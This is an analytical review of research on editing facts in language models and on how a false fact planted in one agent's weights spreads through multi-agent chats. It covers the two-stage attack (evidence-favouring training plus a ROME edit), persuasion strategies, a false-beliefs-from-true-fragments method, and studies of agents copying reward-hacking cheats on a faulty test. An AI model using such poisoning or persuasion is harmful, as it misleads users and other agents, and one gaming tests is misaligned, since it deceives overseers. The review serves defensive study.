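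*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) provides direct evidence for an outdated middle step. Shi fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on new facts and examined the vector for the middle item of each chain. At the layer where the second step finishes using this vector, it was closer to the new item than to the old one in only 38% of questions. When Shi replaced it with the model's own vector for the new item and changed nothing else, accuracy rose from between 0.21 and 0.28, depending on the training method, to about 0.55. This replacement should have helped much less if a direct link from the first item to the last had caused most of the failures. Because the experiment used fine-tuning and not ROME, it doesn't show how many of Ju's cases each explanation accounts for.

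Shortcuts do exist in larger models. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model used both an intermediate step through Texas and a shortcut. Replacing Texas with California inside the model changed the answer from Austin to Sacramento. Ju's hypothesis is right that shortcuts exist, but the study's figure of 15 to 24% of cases probably overstates how often they are the cause.

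### Setting the shortcut neurons to zero

To remedy this, Ju and colleagues took the chains whose first and last items appeared together more than ten times, found the neurons that were crucial for all three versions of the multi-hop question, and set those neurons to zero.

| Model and editor | Shortcut failures, before → after (%) | Success, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEND | 25.83 → 25.35 | 29.15 → 29.62 |
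| GPT-J, ROME | 18.80 → 17.52 | 13.67 → 15.77 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 25.92 → 22.13 | 12.53 → 14.05 |
| LLaMA-2, MEND | 31.06 → 21.47 | 24.97 → 23.75 |
| LLaMA-2, ROME | 32.10 → 25.36 | 17.66 → 19.18 |
| LLaMA-2, MEMIT | 29.34 → 22.12 | 17.46 → 20.13 |

The largest gain in success came with MEMIT on LLaMA-2, where success rose by less than three points while shortcut failures fell by about seven. With MEND, the remedy barely helped GPT-J, and it lowered success on LLaMA-2 even though shortcut failures fell by almost ten points. The models must have replaced many of the old answers with other wrong ones. The share of cases with all three questions right fell in five of the six rows.

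The test also favours the remedy, because the researchers apparently chose the neurons with the same questions they used to measure the result. MQuAKE supplies three questions per chain, and the paper mentions no others. The method also picks out neurons that make the old answer more likely, so zeroing them should make that answer rarer whether it came from a shortcut or from an outdated middle step. The paper doesn't report a comparison with zeroing the same number of other neurons, which would have helped.

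Ju and colleagues write that nobody could check every chain of facts this way, and that a full solution has to come in pre-training, when the model forms the links. In their ethics statement, they say they are apprehensive about using language models in "security-sensitive domains" because of shortcuts and possible confusion after an edit, and they call for stricter ethical scrutiny.

### Do knowledge neurons hold knowledge?

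Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same neuron-finding method to grammar. In BERT, they traced the choice between singular "this" or "that" and plural "these" or "those" to two neurons, one for each number. Suppressing the plural neuron made plural words less likely, but it did the same to "scattered", which isn't plural but tends to occur with plural nouns. Suppressing the neurons overturned at most 5.2% of the model's choices. Niu and colleagues conclude that such neurons hold "token expression patterns", or regularities in how words occur together, rather than knowledge.

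They found similar limits in ROME. After an edit that made Rome the capital of Canada, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but still called Ottawa the capital of Canada when the sentence started with "Ottawa".

Ju and colleagues knew of this criticism and replied that they wanted to compare how a model reaches its answers, not to find where it stores facts. This is a fair defence of the overlap measure but a weaker one of the remedy, which requires the neurons to carry the shortcut itself, not just a tendency to produce the word "Asia".

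### Multi-hop editing in 2025 and 2026

The older editors still do badly when a model has to answer at once. In tests by Yao and colleagues on LLaMA-3 8B, ROME scored 17.6% on MQuAKE and MEMIT scored 11.5%. Their method, CaKE, which trains the model on practice tasks that use the new fact, scored 57.3%. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) reports that inserting a fact at several layers raised ROME's accuracy on two-hop questions by 15.5 points, but reduced specificity and made the wording less natural.

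Shi showed that such averages mix two tasks. In the Twitter example, the answer, "Latvia", is the word the edit taught the model to produce, but in the Olympics example the edit teaches "France" and the answer is "Europe". On questions like the Olympics one, CaKE scored only 0.27 to 0.34, about the same as plain fine-tuning. Shi added a training term that makes the vector for a phrase such as "the host country of the next Olympic Games" match the model's usual vector for "France". This raised accuracy to between 0.62 and 0.71 on three models. The same models had scored 0.51 to 0.54 on these chains with their original facts.

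A more laborious approach is to train the model on many texts written as if the false fact were true. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 synthetic documents per fact. The model then usually applied the fact in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven after learning that cakes bake at 450°F. AlphaEdit did not produce this kind of transfer.

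Letting the model reason in writing makes the biggest difference. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, put multi-hop questions to edited models as ordinary chat messages. Qwen3.5-9B scored 65.8 out of 100 for agreement with the new fact after a ROME edit, compared with 6.4 before it. Of its answers, 56.7% got full marks and 24.2% got none. In 81.3% of the correct answers, the model worked through the steps in order. Once it has written "France", it can read the word back from its own text, so it no longer depends on the edit reaching the right layer. Ju's failure rates are therefore a poor guide to current chat models that reason in writing, and a falsehood planted by an attacker now affects more related answers.

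## How a false fact planted in one agent spreads to others

An attacker who edits a fact in one agent may also be able to change the answers of other agents, simply by letting them talk to it. Ju, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Flooding Spread of Manipulated Knowledge in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Communities*, tested this in simulated group chats. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A model tends to accept a false claim that comes with evidence, even if the evidence is invented.
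2. An agent with altered weights can invent such evidence.
3. Platforms admit agents whose weights they did not train.
4. A false belief can therefore spread through a group without anyone writing a malicious prompt.

Ju and colleagues imagine a platform where outside developers contribute agents, such as one where medical agents discuss a patient. The platform writes every agent's prompt, so the attacker can't tell an agent to lie. The attacker can only alter the weights of one agent, called the injected agent, before it joins the group. The other agents are benign.

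The attack has two stages. The attacker first trains the agent to prefer answers full of evidence over short ones, whether or not the evidence is real. The attacker then uses the editing method ROME to replace one fact the agent has learned, such as the sport Kenny Lofton plays. The attacker doesn't tell the agent to persuade anyone in either stage.

### Does invented evidence persuade a model?

Ju and colleagues began with single models. They took questions from two standard collections, CounterFact and zsRE, and asked them in four ways: with no extra text, after stating a false answer, and after a passage of invented evidence for that answer, which either the model itself or GPT-4 had written. These are the percentages of false answers:

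| Model and dataset | Question alone | Told the false answer | Own evidence | GPT-4's evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B, CounterFact | 1.5 | 47.7 | 87.1 | 95.3 |
| Vicuna 7B, zsRE | 5.2 | 71.2 | 88.7 | 90.9 |
| LLaMA 3 8B, CounterFact | 1.4 | 75.7 | 90.6 | 96.1 |
| LLaMA 3 8B, zsRE | 5.1 | 87.4 | 85.9 | 92.1 |
| Gemma 7B, CounterFact | 1.0 | 96.0 | 96.7 | 99.9 |
| Gemma 7B, zsRE | 4.3 | 90.5 | 97.4 | 95.2 |

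Evidence makes a large difference for Vicuna on CounterFact, but elsewhere the bare statement accounts for most of the effect. LLaMA 3's own evidence has no added effect on zsRE, and Gemma accepts 96% of the CounterFact falsehoods without any evidence. The models are therefore more credulous than the argument requires, which fits Jeripity Venkata's finding that one unsupported sentence can overturn most answers even in much newer models.

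The models also knew fewer of the true answers than these rates suggest. With no extra text, Vicuna answered only 50.5% of the CounterFact questions and 22.6% of the zsRE questions correctly, and Gemma did worse on both, so in many cases the false claim probably filled a gap in the model's knowledge rather than replacing a fact it knew.

The models' own evidence worked nearly as well as GPT-4's in most rows of the table, which supports the claim that an agent can invent the evidence it needs. However, the models seem to have written these passages on request, so the test doesn't show that an edited agent would produce them unasked in the middle of a conversation.

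The later paper *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (Ju, Chen and colleagues, 2025) casts more doubt on the role of evidence. Models tried to persuade each other of CounterFact falsehoods, with or without instructions to use one of eleven strategies. When each model was both persuader and listener, unguided messages succeeded 29.0% of the time for LLaMA 3.1 8B, 44.4% for Qwen 2.5 7B and 68.1% for Falcon 3 7B. Asking for high-quality arguments helped LLaMA slightly but hurt the other two, with rates of 31.5%, 41.1% and 64.6%. Using the "fluency effect", the tendency to believe what is easy to process, worked much better, at 40.8%, 53.2% and 76.1%. Flattery did worse than no strategy on every model.

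No strategy was best for every model and subject. Ju and colleagues therefore trained the three open models to choose their own strategies, using earlier successes and failures as examples. They call the improvement significant in the abstract, but when the prompt included no strategy, success rose by less than two points for LLaMA and Falcon and fell by almost four for Qwen.

LLaMA 3.1's persuasion rate of 29.0% is also far below the 90.6% that LLaMA 3 reached with its own evidence in 2024. The two models are closely related, so the difference probably comes mostly from the prompts. Any single persuasion rate should therefore be read as partly a result of the prompts used.

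### Five agents in one chat

For the main experiment, Ju and colleagues put five copies of the same model in a chat room, gave them random personalities and had them discuss one fact for three rounds. Every agent could read every message, and the injected agent spoke first. They repeated this for 1,000 facts from each dataset. The table shows how often agents gave the false answer:

| Model and dataset | Injected agent, alone (%) | Injected agent, in group (%) | Benign agents, edit only (%) | Benign agents, both stages (%) |
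|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, CounterFact | 98.60 | 62.70 | 23.13 | 42.25 |
| LLaMA 3, CounterFact | 80.60 | 79.50 | 36.00 | 38.43 |
| Gemma, CounterFact | 93.40 | 61.70 | 47.28 | 50.85 |
| Vicuna, zsRE | 90.10 | 53.60 | 29.75 | 43.28 |
| LLaMA 3, zsRE | 73.00 | 44.00 | 18.63 | 22.15 |
| Gemma, zsRE | 66.20 | 50.10 | 37.28 | 40.33 |

One altered agent can change what the others say. Benign agents on their own never gave the false answer in this test. The paper reports no group chats without an injected agent, but a later study discussed below found that unattacked groups almost never adopt a chosen falsehood.

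Training the agent to favour evidence added 19 points for Vicuna on CounterFact, but only 2.4 for LLaMA 3 and 3.6 for Gemma. On zsRE, the gains were 13.5, 3.5 and 3.1 points, respectively. This matches the single-model results, where Vicuna most needed evidence to accept a claim. For the other two models, the edit alone produced nearly the whole effect.

Injected agents also tended to give the false answer less often in a group than alone. On CounterFact, Vicuna's injected agent gave it 98.6% of the time alone and 62.7% in the group. Gemma's rate fell by about as much, while LLaMA 3's hardly changed on CounterFact but fell from 73% to 44% on zsRE. The benign agents may have persuaded the injected agent to return to the true answer. It's also possible that a long conversation weakens the edit, which in Vicuna already failed on almost half of the reworded questions. The paper doesn't report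 how often the injected agent returned to the true answer, which would help distinguish these explanations.

Harmful claims spread less. GPT-4 rewrote the false answers to be insulting or damaging, claiming for example that Bernard Rubin died of a drug overdose instead of tuberculosis. Benign agents adopted between 9.8% and 18.0% of these claims, a lower rate that Ju and colleagues attribute to the models' safety training. But single models accepted 59 to 95% of the same kind of claim when it came with their own evidence, and the injected agents seldom stuck to it in the group. On CounterFact, the rate at which injected Vicuna agents did so fell from 97.0% to 24.7%. Harmful claims may therefore have spread less largely because the injected agents stopped making them. Some claims were also nonsensical, such as that Lofton plays the sport of "beggar".

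The researchers ran MMLU before and after the attack, since a drop in the agent's general ability might reveal the attack. Vicuna went from 48.50% to 48.51% and LLaMA 3 stayed at 66.59%. Gemma stayed at about 13.7%, but random guessing on four-option questions gives 25%, so its score is little evidence of preserved ability.

### Stored conversations

A benign agent may keep the chat and consult it later. To test the effect of this, Ju and colleagues stored the conversations for retrieval-augmented generation, with each message as a separate entry, and questioned agents that no longer had the chat in context. The agents gave the false CounterFact answer 27 to 41% of the time with Vicuna, 37 to 40% with LLaMA 3 and 39 to 51% with Gemma, depending on how many entries they retrieved. On zsRE, the range across models was 19 to 32%. For harmful CounterFact claims, the rate was 17 to 23% with LLaMA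 3 and Gemma but at most 5% with Vicuna.

These results matter in practice because the falsehood can take effect long after the attacker's agent is gone. Ju and colleagues go further and call this the second hop of a chain. But the injected agent wrote three of the 15 messages in each stored chat, and the paper doesn't mention removing them, so the later agent may well have read the injected agent's own words.

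### Do benign agents pass it on?

The group experiment can't show that each convinced agent convinces others, as the word "flooding" suggests, because every agent reads the injected agent's messages directly. Adoption rose from round to round, but repetition by the injected agent would produce the same rise.

With Vicuna on CounterFact, benign agents adopted the false answer in 45.8% of cases in a group of two, 41.2% in a group of three, 42.25% in a group of five and 28.75% in a group of ten. A group of two has no third agent to relay the false answer, so direct persuasion alone can produce a rate as high as any in the larger groups. But the rate was only slightly lower in the group of five, where the injected agent wrote a fifth of the messages instead of half. Benign agents relaying the false answer could have compensated for the injected agent's smaller share.

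Speaking order had a larger effect, with no obvious pattern:

| Injected agent speaks | Vicuna (%) | LLaMA 3 (%) | Gemma (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 42.25 | 38.43 | 50.85 |
| In random order | 48.70 | 56.60 | 55.58 |
| Last | 31.15 | 49.48 | 21.93 |

Ju and colleagues suggest that a random speaking order keeps benign agents from settling into scepticism, and that speaking first frames the discussion. They tested neither idea, and LLaMA 3 adopted more falsehoods when the injected agent spoke last than when it spoke first. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) found that other agents in three-agent debates adopted a misinformed agent's answer in 24 to 62% of disagreements when that agent spoke last, and in 0 to 17% when it spoke first.

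Later studies give better evidence on whether agents relay false facts. In *Believed but Not Said* (2026), Huang, Zou and colleagues ran ten-agent discussions with six newer models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The attackers' weights were not altered, and they kept asserting one false answer. Without an attacker, 0.6% of benign agents ended up with that answer. One attacker raised this to 44.8%, and three raised it to 60.5%.

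With three attackers, a benign agent's chance of switching to the false answer in a given round was 9% if no other benign agent had switched and 66% if five or more had. Huang and colleagues conclude that benign agents pass the falsehood on. I would expect some of this rise even if they didn't, because a fact that one agent gives up easily will also be given up easily by its copies.

They also asked each agent for its answer in private. In rounds after the attackers had spoken, agents privately gave the false answer 51.6% of the time but endorsed it in the chat only 19.7% of the time. When the researchers asked for the agent's own view instead of an answer based on the discussion, agents kept 86.4% of their false answers. So these agents were mostly not just reporting what the group had said. Ju's experiments do not rule out that agents were only doing that.

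The cleanest way to test whether a false fact spreads secondhand is to stop most agents from seeing the source's messages. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) did this with ideologies instead of facts. They put one agent with a specially evolved prompt into a team of six coding agents. When that agent could message only one teammate, who could message the rest, the ideology rarely spread beyond that teammate. *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026) follows false testimony as agents retell it, including after the agent who gave it has left the discussion.

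Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found that agents passed on cheating much more. The agents had to solve programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by breaking a rule. In networks of 256 agents, each could see the work of six neighbours, and one planted agent cheated in every round. Where honest agents posted no warnings, 30% of the unscripted agents (about 57 per network) were cheating three rounds after copying began, although only six agents could see the planted cheater. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others.

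Not all of this was copying, because some agents cheated before any neighbour had. A cheat also differs from a false fact because an agent that copies it passes the test. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Still, Vaid shows that behaviour can spread well beyond the agents that see its source, which the 2024 experiment could not show.

### When the group has another way to succeed

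In a follow-up study, *Investigating the Adaptive Robustness with Knowledge Conflicts in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (also listed as *When Disagreements Elicit Robustness*), Ju, Wang and colleagues (2025) found almost no harm from planting a false fact. They built programming teams with a project manager, three coders and an agent that ran the code. They then edited one coder's knowledge of something the task needed, for example replacing the fact that Python's "set()" removes duplicates from a list with the false claim that "distinct()" does.

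After a ROME edit, the share of tests the team's code passed fell from 30.73% to 29.94% with LLaMA 3.1 and from 71.46% to 70.98% with Qwen 2.5. Ju and colleagues say the teams compensate by finding other ways to do the task. In one example, a team that had always used "append()" avoided it in three of five attempts after the edit. Across all tasks, such avoidance rose by only about 1.5 to 5.6 points for the two models with complete figures. With ten false facts per task, the LLaMA team delivered code in only 62% of attempts, down from 99%.

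They offer two reasons for the contrast with 2024. The earlier attack also trained the agent to persuade, and a factual question has only one right answer, while a program can be written in many ways. The second reason is more convincing, because LLaMA 3 spread 36% of the CounterFact falsehoods in the 2024 experiment without persuasion training.

The paper also claims that milder conflicts improve teamwork, citing a rise in success from 30.73% to 46.83% when Qwen and InternLM replaced two of the LLaMA coders. But Qwen is much better at coding than LLaMA in this study, which may fully explain the gain.

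### Are newer models harder to fool?

Vicuna, LLaMA 3 and Gemma are small models from 2023 and 2024, and some results suggest that stronger models resist better. GPT-4o resisted persuasion far better than the three open models in Ju's 2025 study. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that an ideology of AI supremacy spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4, and they call the risk "real but currently limited".

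A wrong birthplace is harder to recognise as suspect than an ideology of that sort. In Huang's discussions, 19 to 74% of benign agents adopted a single attacker's false answer, depending on the model and dataset. Knowing more did not protect them. Two models each knew 85% of the CounterFact answers, but under three attackers one abandoned 25% of those answers and the other 80%. *Lying with Truths* (2026) describes a method that builds a false belief out of true fragments. It reports success rates of 74.4% against proprietary models and 70.6% against open ones, with models specialised in reasoning more susceptible.

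Vaid's results differ sharply by developer. Among agents running GPT-5.6-luna, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Resistance seems to depend on the specific model and falsehood, and general ability predicts it poorly.

### Defences

In the 2024 paper, Ju and colleagues propose, but do not test, "guardian" agents that watch a conversation and correct errors, fact-checking tools that compare claims with trusted databases, and system prompts that tell agents to question new information.

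Becker and colleagues gave a misleading passage to some or all of the agents in a group, then added a sentence to the prompt warning that the extra information might be unreliable. When all three agents had read the passage, the warning raised accuracy by up to 18 points under voting, and it did not significantly lower accuracy when the passage was true. When only one agent was misinformed, the warning raised accuracy by 6 to 10 points on some tasks. The result applies only partly to Ju's setting, because the sentence warned agents about a passage and not about each other. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that a brief warning about self-propagating ideas made agents almost immune to them, but such a warning describes the attack in advance.

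Becker's version of the guardian, which listed unsupported claims just before the vote, did worse and never raised accuracy. The agents had already stated their answers by then, so a checker probably has to act earlier. ARGUS, the system in *Goal-Aware Identification and Rectification of Misinformation in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), is designed to do that by correcting messages as they pass between agents.

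Vaid's experiments also suggest that the timing of a warning matters. A warning from an honest agent in the team chat cut the number of agents who cheated from 54 of 84 to 18. Once the shared record showed the cheat as accepted, 82% still cheated after a warning. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record copied it. A guardian that labels a false claim but leaves it in the chat could fail in the same way. Vaid did not test whether deleting the rejected work would stop the copying.
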